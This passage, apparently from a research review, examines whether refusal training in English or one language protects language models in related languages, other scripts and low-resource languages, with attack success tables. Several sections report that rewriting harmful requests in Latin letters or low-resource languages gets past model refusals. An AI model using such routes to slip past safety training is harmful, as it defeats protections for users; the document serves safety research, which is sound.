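Data quality also differs between languages. A researcher who reviewed 100 pairs in each language, using machine translation, judged the dispreferred answer to be dangerous in 93 of the English pairs, but in only 63 each of the French and Latvian pairs and 57 of the German ones. DPO gets less training signal from a pair whose "harmful" answer is harmless. This gives English an advantage unrelated to how well refusals carry over, and it may be one reason why adding languages didn't help the 8B model.

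### Where English-only training failed

English-only refusal training does not always protect Italian, even though Italian has plenty of text, shares a script with English and belongs to the same language family. In RefusEU, attack success in Italian after English-only training was low, at 2.86% for the 8B model and 3.65% for the 70B model. But in *AI Safety Lost in Translation*, Wu and Brandao (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning on English data with fine-tuning on English and Italian data, using small versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. English-only training sometimes failed to make the models safer in Italian, and it made some of them worse.

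Adding Italian wasn't a reliable remedy either. Bilingual fine-tuning repeatedly did worse than the other methods Wu and Brandao tried, while changing the model's instructions was generally effective. So when English-only training fails, the fine-tuning itself may be at fault, in which case translating the data would add expense without solving the problem.

*Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) reports even less consistent results. The training used 802 English attack requests with safe answers, with or without translations, and changed only a small selected part of each model. The table shows attack success on AdvBench-x, a multilingual version of the harmful requests that Yong and colleagues used in 2023.

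| Model | Before training | English only | English and translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.22% | 7.22% | 0.22% |
| Qwen3 8B | 15.60% | 12.20% | 1.13% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.77% | 42.88% | 0.33% |

Refusal training in English alone helped Llama a great deal and Qwen slightly, but Gemma gave more than five times as many harmful answers after it as before. Adding translations worked very well for all three models. But it also multiplied the number of examples, so this comparison, like the one in RefusEU, can't separate the effect of translation from the effect of more data.

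The Gemma result is hard to believe without a second experiment. Although attack success against Gemma also rose on MultiJail after English-only training, from 10.93% to 23.49%, *Who Transfers Safety?* elsewhere lists results for Gemma and Llama after another kind of training that are identical to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. For Qwen, English-only training made little difference on MultiJail, where attack success went from 19.86% to 21.72%.

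The training method may explain part of the disagreement. Both encouraging studies, by Li and colleagues and by Krasnodębska and colleagues, used DPO. Wu and Brandao used supervised fine-tuning, and the training in *Who Transfers Safety?* also raised the probability of safe answers without contrasting them with harmful ones. Perhaps lowering the probability of harmful answers carries over to other languages better than learning to reproduce an English refusal. This is only a guess, because the studies also differ in their models, data and tests. Training one model both ways on the same English data would check it.

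### Is English enough?

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English-only training is insufficient for safety in other languages. Their 70B results support this, but they also show that English-only training provided 93% of the best improvement. The two claims are compatible, and which matters more depends on the model a developer starts with.

English data is an excellent first step for a model that doesn't refuse at all, but few developers have such a model. Theirs usually refuse most harmful requests in English already, so they already have most of the 93% benefit and need to know how to reduce the harmful answers that remain. In the 70B model, the remaining harmful answers were mostly in languages other than English, and the mixtures with more languages left fewer of them.

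RefusEU may also overstate how well English training would work in use. Its training and test requests come from the same generator and cover the same 14 categories of harm, so the models were trained in English on requests very similar to those in the test. The training data contained no harmless requests, and Krasnodębska and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, so some of the improvement could come from models refusing more requests of every kind, including harmless ones.

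Training on more English refusals of the same kind would probably do little for a model that is already safe in English. Before Neuwinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B further, its attack success rate averaged 21.5% across their 60 languages but was only 1.3% in English, so few harmful English requests remained for it to learn to refuse. New English examples would be more useful if they covered kinds of harm that the model doesn't yet refuse in any language.

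## Whether training in one language protects its relatives

In RefusEU, the 70B model's refusals stayed weakest in Slovenian after English-only training. A developer who can't find reviewers for Slovenian might translate the refusal data into Polish or Czech instead, hoping that some of the benefit carries over. This hope is reasonable because related languages share vocabulary and grammar. If training in one well-chosen language could protect its whole branch, a developer covering a hundred languages would need to translate the data into perhaps twenty or thirty.

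RefusEU contains the most detailed published test of this idea. In its results, most of the apparent advantage for related languages shrinks or disappears after allowing for the fact that some languages are better to train on than others.

### One training language at a time

Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each language, again starting from a version without refusals. They tested every copy on the 1,400 requests in each of the 12 languages. The table shows a third of the 144 attack success rates. The last column, which is not in the original, averages each row over the 11 languages that the copy had not seen in refusal training.

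| Training language | Spanish | Portuguese | Polish | Czech | Lithuanian | Latvian | Average, 11 other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.46% | 70.21% | 78.96% | 58.79% | 41.93% | 53.89% | – |
| English | 0.43% | 0.36% | 2.04% | 2.41% | 3.41% | 6.16% | 2.67% |
| French | 1.14% | 0.79% | 2.26% | 1.85% | 6.09% | 7.30% | 3.69% |
| Spanish | 0.79% | 1.93% | 6.03% | 7.60% | 18.00% | 23.75% | 8.94% |
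| Portuguese | 2.07% | 4.86% | 6.41% | 7.81% | 20.93% | 26.07% | 12.13% |
| Polish | 4.71% | 5.29% | 3.43% | 5.60% | 14.71% | 19.64% | 8.55% |
| Czech | 5.14% | 5.36% | 3.88% | 1.24% | 16.11% | 18.82% | 8.93% |
| Lithuanian | 18.64% | 14.93% | 20.32% | 15.11% | 4.96% | 13.79% | 15.97% |
| Latvian | 26.07% | 22.07% | 33.00% | 23.89% | 18.04% | 8.07% | 21.99% |

Training in any of the twelve languages lowered attack success in all the others. The smallest drop was in German after training on Slovenian, from 26.18% to 17.06%. Even Latvian, the least effective language to train on, lowered attack success in English from 74.71% to 35.00%. The question is therefore how much more protection a related language gives than an unrelated one.

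Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that safety transfers better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech or Portuguese and Spanish. They argue that the two languages in each pair have similar attack success rates, whichever language the model was trained on. In the table, the Spanish and Portuguese columns do look alike.

But similar columns don't show that training on one language helps the other, because the two may just respond alike to refusal training in general. More distantly related languages can also have similar columns. Excluding copies trained on either language in a pair, the rates for Portuguese and Spanish differ by 1.7 percentage points on average, and those for Polish and Czech by 3.1. The rates for Polish and Spanish, which belong to different branches, differ by 2.6 points, less than those for Polish and Czech.

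### Relatives against English and French

A more direct check is to compare how well different training languages protected the same test language. Training on Czech cut the rate of harmful answers to Polish requests from 78.96% to 3.88%, or about 54 of the 1,400 requests. But the rate was lower after training on English (2.04%, or about 29 requests), French (2.26%) and even German (2.89%).

The same pattern is clearer in the Baltic languages. Latvian and Lithuanian are each other's only living close relatives. Attack success in Latvian was 13.79% after training on Lithuanian, 8.07% after training on Latvian itself and 6.16% after training on English. A developer limited to one language would have protected Latvian speakers better with English data than with data in either Baltic language.

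For each of the 12 test languages in the table, the best training language other than itself was English or French. In eight of the 12, English or French data worked better than the language's own data, though the difference was under half a point in Spanish and Slovenian. German was the only language whose best outside source, English, came from its own branch.

So in this experiment, a developer choosing a single training language should not choose a relative of the language they care about. Relatedness could still help, though. English and French work well as training languages for every language in the table, and that advantage may be large enough to hide a smaller benefit from relatedness. To see that benefit, one has to compare the results of training in Czech with what one would expect from Czech, rather than with the results of training in English.

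### Separating relatedness from the strength of a training language

Each rate in the table depends on at least two things besides relatedness. Some training languages work better than others in general, and some test languages are harder to protect. Both can be removed with a simple calculation. Call the attack success rate in language *j* after training on language *i* *y_ij*. Subtract the average for that training language (the row mean) and the average for that test language (the column mean), then add back the overall mean, because the subtraction has removed it twice:

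$$r_{ij} = y_{ij} - \bar{y}_{i\cdot} - \bar{y}_{\cdot j} + \bar{y}, \qquad i \neq j$$

All the means leave out the cells where the training and test languages are the same. The residual, *r_ij*, is the part of the rate that the general strength of *i* and the general difficulty of *j* don't account for. If relatives protect each other, their residuals should be negative. Krasnodębska and colleagues did not calculate the residuals and averages below, which use only the rates in their table.

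Take Latvian after training on Lithuanian. The rate is 13.79%. Training on Lithuanian gives an average of 15.97% in the other languages, Latvian has an average of 17.64% after training on the other languages, and the overall mean is 10.31%:

$$13.79 - 15.97 - 17.64 + 10.31 = -9.51$$

Because Lithuanian is a weak training language and Latvian is a difficult test language, the expected rate for the pair was about 23.3%. The actual rate was 9.5 points lower, so training in Lithuanian helped Latvian much more than it helped most languages, though still less than training in English did.

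| Group | Training-test pairs | Average residual | Pairs below expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germanic (English, German) | 2 | −1.6 points | 1 |
| Romance (Italian, French, Spanish, Portuguese) | 12 | −0.3 points | 7 |
| Slavic (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian) | 12 | −1.6 points | 10 |
| Baltic (Lithuanian, Latvian) | 2 | −8.6 points | 2 |
| All pairs within a branch | 28 | −1.6 points | 20 |
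| All pairs across branches | 104 | +0.4 points | not counted |

Attack success averaged 7.6% when the training and test languages shared a branch and 11.0% when they didn't, a gap of about 3.5 points. Adjusting for which languages have relatives in the sample and how strong those languages are reduces the gap to 2.0 points.

Training in a language from the same branch, rather than a different one, lowers attack success by two points. This is small compared with the differences between training languages, whose average attack success rates range from 2.7% for English to 22.0% for Latvian, a gap of about 19 points.

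The calculation is slightly flawed because leaving out the diagonal excludes the difficult Latvian column from Latvian's row mean but not from the others. A least-squares fit of the same model corrects for this and gives −1.0 for Germanic, −1.5 for Slavic, −10.0 for Baltic and 0.0 for Romance, which had shown a tiny benefit before the correction.

Percentage points may also be the wrong unit, since a fall of 2 points means more when the rate is 4% than when it is 20%. An alternative is to calculate each pair's expected rate as the row mean times the column mean, divided by the overall mean. Actual rates were then below expectation in every branch, by 7% for the Romance pairs, 16% for the Slavic, 42% for the Germanic and 44% for the Baltic, but the Germanic and Baltic figures rest on two pairs each.

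A negative residual is also not a reason to pick a language. Training on Latvian gave Lithuanian an attack success rate of 18.04%, 7.6 points lower than expected, but of the other ten training languages, all but Portuguese protected Lithuanian better. The residual is large because training on Latvian protected the other languages so little.

### Close relatives and distant ones

Averaging over a branch may hide a benefit that exists only between very close relatives. Czech and Slovak speakers can largely understand each other, and the residuals are −3.6 for Slovak after Czech training and −4.7 for Czech after Slovak training. Portuguese and Spanish are also very close, with residuals of −3.7 and −8.2. We would expect residuals like these if refusals carried over more between languages that share vocabulary.

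Other relatives in the same branches did worse than expected. After training on French, attack success was 13.36% in Italian (a residual of +9.5) but no higher than 7.3% in any other language. After training on Slovak, it was 17.14% in Slovenian (a residual of +5.8). If refusals carried over throughout a branch, both rates should have been lower.

The examples that Krasnodębska and colleagues chose therefore hold up fairly well individually, but don't represent their branches. Perhaps close relatives help and distant ones don't, but that is only a guess, because anyone who looks through 28 residuals for favourable ones will find some, and then find a reason why those languages are special.

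### Why some languages are better to train on

How well the model knows each language could explain why English and French did well and why Latvian and Lithuanian, which probably have the least text of the twelve, are at the bottom of the ranking. It doesn't explain the middle, where Polish (8.6%) and Czech (8.9%) were better to train on than Italian (11.4%) and Portuguese (12.1%), even though Meta lists only Italian and Portuguese as supported languages. Training on a language the model knows well is decent advice on this evidence, but it isn't enough to predict that French would beat Portuguese by 8 points.

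Differences in the quality of the refusal data don't explain the ranking either. In the manual review of RefusEU, French and Latvian had the same number of flawed pairs, yet French was the second-best training language and Latvian the worst. Polish had the fewest flawed pairs but ranked fourth.

The language of the replies also complicates the comparison. After training on Czech, the model answered only 23.5% of the Polish requests in Polish, down from 91.1% before any refusal training. After training on Lithuanian, it answered only 10.9% of the Latvian requests in Latvian, so the best-looking residual among the Baltic pairs comes mostly from replies that a Latvian speaker might not be able to read. After training on English, the model replied in the language of the request more often, answering 75.9% of the Polish requests in Polish and 53.2% of the Latvian requests in Latvian.

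Some of these figures are strange. After training on German refusals, the model replied in German to only 17.0% of German requests, even though the training rewarded German answers. The Spanish and Portuguese figures mostly don't have this problem. After training on Portuguese, the model replied in Spanish to 99.4% of Spanish requests, and after training on Spanish, it replied in Portuguese to 94.6% of Portuguese requests. This pair is therefore the best evidence in the table that training on a close relative helps.

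### How far the European result reaches

Each rate is based on 1,400 requests, so chance in the choice of requests adds little uncertainty, about 1 point either way at an attack success rate of 4%. Chance in training could matter much more, but it can't be measured from the table, which reports only one run per language. The Slovak results are a reason for caution. Attack success in Slovak was 1.87% after training on French, 8.36% after Spanish, 23.71% after Portuguese and 25.32% after Italian, and nothing about these four Romance languages makes such a spread likely. If repeating the Italian run moved its Slovak rate by 10 points, a 2-point benefit from training on a related language could easily be due to chance.

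The single-language runs also used only the 8B model. Training in a related language might help more in the 70B model, because English-only training left more room for improvement there. Nobody seems to have run the single-language comparison on a large model.

All twelve languages are European, use the Latin script and belong to the Indo-European family. Even the pairs from different branches are therefore distantly related, so the table can't show what would happen between unrelated languages such as Polish and Hungarian. If training in one language also gives its distant relatives a little protection, the 2-point figure understates the full benefit of being related. The table also can't show what would happen between relatives with different scripts, such as Hindi and Urdu.

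The most important gap for a developer is that each copy of the model was trained on only one language. Developers already have English data and need to decide what to add to it. Czech could protect Polish less well than English does and still be the best second language, if training on Czech stopped attacks that English training missed. Testing this would take three copies of the model, all trained on the same number of examples: one on English alone, one on English and Czech, and one on English and an equally strong language from another branch.

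### Indonesian, Javanese and Sundanese

The clearest evidence from outside Europe comes from the Austronesian family. In *IndoSafety*, Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Sailor2 8B, a model built for Southeast Asian languages, on 2,014 harmful prompts with safe answers from GPT-4o, all in formal Indonesian. They tested it on 500 other prompts, with versions in colloquial Indonesian and two regional languages of Indonesia, Javanese and Sundanese, that native speakers had checked.

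| Test language | Unsafe answers before | Unsafe answers after | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal Indonesian | 40.2% | 7.0% | 83% |
| Colloquial Indonesian | 32.8% | 5.8% | 82% |
| Javanese | 39.2% | 9.0% | 77% |
| Sundanese | 35.6% | 9.0% | 75% |

Javanese and Sundanese received nearly the full benefit. This is a stronger result than the one for colloquial Indonesian because both are separate languages, not dialects of Indonesian. Scores on six Indonesian knowledge and reasoning tests barely changed (the largest drop was 0.9 points), so the model had not become safer by losing general ability in Indonesian.

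The benefit was greatest for the requests that refusal training usually targets. Among 125 prompts about malicious uses, such as help with illegal activities, unsafe answers fell from 39 to 1 in formal Indonesian, from 45 to 4 in Javanese and from 32 to 2 in Sundanese. The benefit was smaller for misinformation, where unsafe answers to 54 prompts fell from 33 to 15 in formal Indonesian and by about as much in the other two languages. Refusing is often the wrong response to these prompts, because a safe answer has to correct a false claim, and the model first has to know that the claim is false. The unsafe answers that remained in Javanese and Sundanese thus mostly reflected problems that the training had also failed to fix in Indonesian.

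Azmi and colleagues suggest that safety training in a standard, high-resource variety can carry over to related low-resource ones. It clearly did in their tests, but they didn't test an unrelated language, so we can't tell whether relatedness helped. In the European results, training on French lowered attack success on Czech from 58.79% to 1.85%, while training on Polish, a Slavic language like Czech, lowered it to 5.60%. Someone who trained on Polish and tested only on Czech could easily have credited the drop to the language family.

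Testing the same fine-tuned model in Thai or Vietnamese would supply the missing comparison. Training a second copy on the English originals of the prompts would also help, since many of the prompts came from English test sets. The study also did not test for over-refusal.

### Indic, Turkic and African languages

No published experiment seems to have trained refusals in one Indic, Bantu or Turkic language and tested them in another from the same group, with an unrelated language as a control. *CREST* compared Hindi, Kannada and Sindhi as training languages, but for safety classifiers, which don't write refusals. Neuwinger and colleagues trained on 44 languages, so a language they left out will often have had a relative in the training data, and their results can't isolate that relative's effect.

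For African languages, part of the reason is that general training text and safety data are both scarce, according to a review by Lemofouet and colleagues. Measurement is another obstacle. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5 7B on 500 harmful Hausa prompts before giving it any Hausa safety training. By their measure, it already refused 100% of them, but their judge model rated 96.2% of these refusals as low in quality, and Qwen often failed to engage with the prompt at all.

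This model's refusal rate in Hausa was already 100%, so training in another language, related or not, could not have raised it. The quality of the refusals could still improve. After supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 Hausa examples, the judge rated 45% of refusals as medium or high in quality, up from about 4%. Adding DPO lowered that share to around 5%, although it also cut over-refusal from 24.5% to 11.0%. If training on Hausa itself produces readable refusals less than half the time, training on a related language is unlikely to do better.

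Lack of data is now less of an obstacle to testing this in the Bantu languages. The dataset that Azime and colleagues published includes Shona, Swahili and Zulu, each with at least 960 training prompts and more than 980 test prompts built from separate scenarios. Their fine-tuning combined all ten African languages, so an improvement in Zulu could have come from the Zulu examples. With the same data, researchers could train one copy of a model on Zulu and another on Hausa, which belongs to a different family, and then test both on the Shona prompts. Suppose the Zulu copy refused more of the harmful prompts in readable Shona, without refusing more of the harmless ones, and kept its lead after an adjustment for how well each copy did in other languages. That would be better evidence for protection between relatives than any experiment has yet produced.

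## Whether a shared script helps

Shona, Zulu and Hausa all use the Latin alphabet, as do the languages in RefusEU, so experiments on these languages can't show whether refusals carry over less well to a language with a different script. If script matters more than language family, a developer could translate refusal data into one language per script, such as Russian for Cyrillic and Hindi for Devanagari, and expect the other languages in each script to benefit.

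No published study seems to have tested this plan on refusals. The evidence comes mostly from other tasks, and some apparent effects of script probably have another cause.

### How a script could matter

One possible mechanism is vocabulary overlap. When two languages share tokens, training in one also changes how the model processes those tokens in the other. Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) tested this in *False Friends Are Not Foes* by training 24 small text-generating models, each on English and one other language. Some models kept the tokens the two languages naturally share, while others used separate tokens for each language, so that even a word spelled the same in both became two unrelated tokens. They then fine-tuned each model in English to decide whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or leaves it open, and tested it in the second language, where random guessing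 would score about 33%.

| Test language | Script | Accuracy, natural overlap | Accuracy, no shared tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Latin | 74.59% | 42.67% |
| German | Latin | 69.44% | 35.01% |
| Chinese | Chinese | 63.29% | 36.35% |
| Arabic | Arabic | 61.32% | 32.93% |
| Turkish | Latin | 49.46% | 37.82% |
| Swahili | Latin | 48.24% | 33.75% |

Without shared tokens, almost nothing carried over. But the languages didn't need to share a script, because Chinese and Arabic did better than Turkish and Swahili, which use the same alphabet as English. According to Kallini and colleagues, the useful shared tokens in Chinese and Arabic text are often English words that writers mix in. These models have only 85 million parameters, so they may depend on shared tokens more than a much larger chatbot does.

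Larger models seem able to connect two scripts that have no tokens in common. Serbian is useful for testing this because its speakers use both Cyrillic and Latin letters, and software can convert one to the other without losing anything. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, gave Gemma 3 models 30 sentences in both scripts and recorded which internal features (patterns of activity that often correspond to a concept) each version activated. On average, the two versions of a sentence shared 58% of their combined features, compared with 28% for unrelated sentences. In the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, the figures were 65% and 21%. This makes it plausible that a refusal learned in one script would appear in the other, but doesn't show that it would.

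Rare scripts need more tokens, which could also make requests harder to process, but token count can't be the whole explanation. For Llama 3.1 8B, *5-Dialects-BN* (2026) counted 1.25 tokens per character for Bengali in its own script and 0.40 in Latin letters, yet models did worse with the Latin letters.

The amount of pretraining text in each script may matter more. *Synthetic Dataset Creation and Fine-Tuning of Transformer Models for Question Answering* (2024) compared Serbian models fine-tuned and tested in Latin script with the same models fine-tuned and tested in Cyrillic. All of them did better in Latin, by up to 18.5 percentage points, probably because their pretraining data contained much less Cyrillic text. This would also fit the Bengali result, since most published Bengali presumably uses the native script.

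### Telling script apart from family and resource level

Languages that share a script are often related, and the Latin alphabet has by far the most training text. Simply comparing same-script and different-script pairs therefore mixes the effects of script, relatedness and amount of training text. *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) found that training in one language helped others more when they shared its script, but that this was partly due to which languages were selected. A few comparisons come closer to isolating the effect of script.

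| Comparison | What stays the same | What else differs besides script |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi and Urdu | Grammar and everyday vocabulary | Formal vocabulary, amount of text |
| Arabic and Maltese | Semitic family | Maltese has many Italian and English words |
| Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin | The language | Amount of text in each script |
| Bengali in its own script and in Latin letters | The language | Amount of text, less standard spelling |

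Training on Hindi carried over to Urdu better than the reverse. *Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages* (2025) fine-tuned models to score translations into each language and measured how well the scores agreed with human ratings. On Urdu, the model trained on Hindi did almost as well as the one trained on Urdu (a correlation of 0.39 against 0.40). On Hindi, the model trained on Urdu did clearly worse than the one trained on Hindi (0.48 against 0.58). If the difference in script were the main obstacle, we would expect a loss in both directions. The quality of the human ratings may also differ between the two languages.

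Touileb and Barnes (2021), in *The interplay between language similarity and script*, used Maltese and several other languages to separate the effects of script and language family. They fine-tuned multilingual BERT, an older encoder model (one that labels text instead of writing it), and tested it on Algerian Arabic in Arabic letters. Maltese is related to Arabic but uses Latin letters, while Persian and Urdu are unrelated to Arabic but use its script. For identifying parts of speech, accuracy was 38.4% after training on Maltese, 26.5% after Persian, and 21.6% after Urdu. For recognizing positive and negative comments, training on Urdu gave the best results of the five foreign languages and Maltese the worst. Recognizing a harmful request may be more like the second task, since both depend on the meaning of the whole text, but this is a weak reason to expect the same result.

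Using one language in two scripts is a cleaner test. Touileb and Barnes also trained on Algerian Arabic in one script and tested in the other. Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *BanglaShield*, did the same for Bengali with a safety classifier that sorts requests into four levels of harm. Let *S_ab* be the score after training in script *a* and testing in script *b*, with *N* for the native script and *L* for Latin letters. The cost of changing script is then

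$$G = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(S_{NN} + S_{LL}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(S_{NL} + S_{LN})$$

Both sides of the minus sign include each script once as the training script and once as the test script, so *G* doesn't depend on whether one script is generally easier. Neither study calculated *G*, but their results are enough to do so.

| Task | Native to native | Native to Latin | Latin to Latin | Latin to native | *G* |
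|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali, level of harm | 87.2 | 39.4 | 80.2 | 44.7 | 41.7 |
| Algerian Arabic, parts of speech | 82.5 | 39.9 | 76.3 | 43.6 | 37.7 |
| Algerian Arabic, sentiment | 80.3 | 27.7 | 72.1 | 63.1 | 30.8 |

These losses are very large given that the language stays the same. The Bengali result is especially striking because the classifier's base model had already seen paired text in native and Latin letters before fine-tuning. When Kabir and colleagues trained on Bengali mixed with English, Hindi or Urdu words, the safety data included some Latin letters, but the classifier still scored only 42.9 on requests written entirely in them. Training on all three forms together gave scores of at least 84.4 on each, but used three times as many examples.

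### Older encoders and current models

Both of those studies used encoder models. Earlier encoder experiments also gave mixed results on vocabulary overlap, with some finding moderate gains from shared tokens and others almost none. Later studies found some of the same benefit from a shared script in text-generating models, mainly in learning to predict text and in recalling facts.

*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much adding one language to a model's original training helps it learn another, across 38 languages. A score of 0 means the added language had no effect, and negative scores mean it hurt. Pairs with the same script averaged −0.23 and pairs with different scripts −0.39, and script had a larger effect than language family. But Urdu interfered with every other language the study considered, so neither its script nor its family was enough to make it helpful.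 *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) changed only the script, by training new models on seven languages converted to Latin letters. The languages then influenced one another more, mostly in helpful ways.

For factual knowledge, *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026) found that a model was about 12 to 13 percentage points more likely to answer correctly if the question used the same script as the language the fact came from. Sharing a language family made no detectable difference once script was taken into account. *Are Multilingual Models Actually Improving?* (2026), however, found weak transfer between scripts on only one of its datasets, *ECLeKTic* (2025), which tests facts mainly available in a single language.

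Fine-tuning an existing model is closer to refusal training. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) fine-tuned current models on Arabic and found no reliable advantage for Hebrew, whose script, like Arabic's, mainly records consonants. The estimated advantage was 4.85 points, with a standard error of 4.16. This result is only weak evidence about sharing a script, because Hebrew and Arabic use different letters.

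### Harmful requests in another script

Minionese, the 18-language benchmark, includes some harmful requests rewritten in another script. Ifebi and colleagues built it from 385 harmful requests and matching harmless ones, and tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For Llama 3.1 8B in Hindi, the attack success rate was 15% on ordinary translations and 99% on versions in Latin letters. Rates were also very high for rewritten Korean and Chinese, but near zero for several languages that normally use the Latin alphabet. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that this weakness depends on a language's script and not on its resource level.

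Some of Ifebi and colleagues' numbers are hard to believe. Yoruba already uses the Latin alphabet, so converting it to Latin letters should change little, but Qwen2.5 7B's attack success rate in Yoruba was 75% on ordinary translations and 0% on the converted ones. They also put that 0% at 38 points below the English rate, which would make the English rate 38%, but they put Russian 48 points below the same rate, which would make the Russian rate negative. Russian is also an exception to the proposed pattern, because it doesn't use the Latin alphabet and Qwen still resisted the rewritten requests.

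A bigger problem with the near-100% rates is that Minionese counts even off-topic replies as successful attacks, and models often misread text in an unfamiliar script. *Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, 2026) tested ten open models on 200 harmful requests in native and Latin letters. For Arabic, refusals fell from 93.2% in native letters to 25.4% in Latin letters, but most of the difference came from off-topic replies, which rose from 1.2% to 64.2%. No model gave specific harmful content in more than 4.5% of its replies to any rewritten set.

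Llama 3.1 8B appears in both studies. Bin Safi found that it refused only 9% of the Hindi requests in Latin letters. Minionese's rule would count the other roughly 91% as successful attacks. But only 34% of the replies addressed the request, and that figure includes the refusals, so about 25% were on-topic answers, and not all of those were harmful.

More refusal data in Latin letters wouldn't directly fix this misreading. When Bin Safi had Gemma 3 4B convert the Hindi requests back to Devanagari before answering, refusals rose from 34% to 86% without any training. Bin Safi expects data in more scripts to help mainly when a model reads the rewritten text well. Such data may matter more as models improve. Gemma 3 27B, the largest model in the study, gave on-topic answers to 14% of harmful Arabic requests in Latin letters, the highest share of any model tested.

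Kabir and colleagues' tests of six chatbots in Bengali support this. Four of them, including Gemma 4 31B and Claude Haiku 4.5, complied with 3 to 9 percentage points more harmful requests in Latin letters than in Bengali script. The other two complied with far fewer in Latin letters, apparently because they didn't understand the requests. For the first four, script affected safety, but much less than the figures in Minionese suggest.

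Sharing the English alphabet explains little of the sharp change between Minionese's second and third resource tiers. The table shows, for each tier, the share of combinations of language and rewriting type that each model mostly refused.

| Model | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 75% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80% | 88% | 50% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 75% | 75% | 31% |

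None of the second-tier languages (Arabic, Russian, Korean and Japanese) uses the Latin alphabet. In the third tier, Turkish, Indonesian and Swahili use it and Hindi doesn't. If sharing an alphabet with English were enough to protect a language, the third tier should have done better than the second. Resource level is a more likely explanation, but each tier has only four or five languages, so one unusual language can change the result a lot.

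*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports a similar result for models that can use software tools. Igbo, which uses the Latin alphabet, had one of the largest safety gaps relative to English. Converting Hindi and Chinese requests to Latin letters made the models accept more harmful requests, so using the same alphabet as English didn't make the models as safe in these languages as in English.

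### One training language per script

The evidence for choosing one training language per script is weak. A shared script often helps a model learn a language or recall a fact, but nobody seems to have trained a model to refuse in one script and tested it in another script of the same language. The closest experiment is the Bengali one, but it used a small classifier, whose failure may not predict what a large chatbot would do.

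Serbian would be a good language for the missing experiment, because researchers could translate the data once and then convert it automatically between Cyrillic and Latin letters. They could train one copy of a model on refusals in Cyrillic and another on the same refusals in Latin letters, with the same harmless examples in both. They would test each copy on new requests in both scripts and calculate *G* from the attack success rates, with the sign reversed because lower rates are safer. They would also need to measure over-refusal, count off-topic replies separately and repeat the training several times.

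That would show whether refusals in Serbian carry over from one script to the other, but not whether training on Russian refusals helps in other languages written in Cyrillic. To test this, researchers could train one copy of the model on Russian refusals and another on refusals in Polish, a Slavic language written in the Latin alphabet, then give both the same Serbian test. If a shared script helps, the Russian copy should do relatively better on Serbian in Cyrillic, and the Polish copy on Serbian in Latin letters. Because the two versions of the Serbian requests would differ only in script, neither language family nor wording could explain that result.

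Even if that test showed a clear benefit, translating refusal data into one language per script wouldn't be enough. In RefusEU, English-only training left the 70B model's refusals much weaker in Slovenian than in English, although both languages use the Latin alphabet.

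## Whether refusals reach unrelated and low-resource languages

Many of the languages a developer can't translate into have little text and no close relative among the languages with good refusal data. Refusals have to carry over to them from unrelated languages, unless the developer translates the data anyway and the model knows the language well enough to learn from it. Translating the data seemed not to work in 2024, but a much larger experiment from October 2026 gave far better results.

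### Translated data for Llama 2

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, started with Llama 2 7B before any safety training. They took safety-related examples from HH-RLHF, a set of English prompts with answers ranked by people, and machine-translated them into four high-resource languages (Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Urdu, Halh Mongolian and Kamba, a Bantu language of Kenya). They fine-tuned one copy of the model on English and all nine translations, one on English alone and one on Kamba alone. They also tried reinforcement learning, in which a separate reward model scores the answers. GPT-4 labelled the replies to harmful requests as harmful, harmless or irrelevant. The table shows the share of relevant replies that were harmful, averaged over the five languages in each group, with English counted as high-resource.

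| Training | High-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| Fine-tuning, English only | 65.6% | 81.6% |
| Fine-tuning, Kamba only | 74.8% | 81.0% |
| Fine-tuning, all ten languages | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, all ten languages | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% |

Fine-tuning on all ten languages lowered the rate by 20.0 percentage points in the high-resource languages but by only 9.8 in the low-resource ones. Kamba data didn't help even in Kamba, where the rate was 74% before training and 75% after.

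Reinforcement learning did worse than fine-tuning, and the reward model was fairly clearly the cause. Its job is to tell good answers from bad ones, and it was right 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but 49.4% in low-resource ones, which is about chance. Training in those languages therefore rewarded harmful answers about as often as safe ones.

Shen and colleagues attributed the whole problem to pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of ordinary text. Their safety data was balanced across languages, so they reasoned that the gap must come from how little Hausa or Kamba text the pretraining data contained. To test this, they repeated the fine-tuning on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra pretraining in several languages. The rate of harmful responses fell by 2.4 points in both the low-resource and the high-resource languages. The explanation is plausible,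 but this test hardly supports it, because the low-resource languages should have improved more if a lack of text was their particular problem.

The way the rate is defined also hides how little the training did. It leaves out irrelevant replies, which made up about three quarters of the replies in the low-resource languages. Multiplying it by the share of relevant replies gives the attack success rate as defined earlier:

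$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{harmful}}{\text{harmful} + \text{harmless}} \times \frac{\text{harmful} + \text{harmless}}{\text{all replies}}$$

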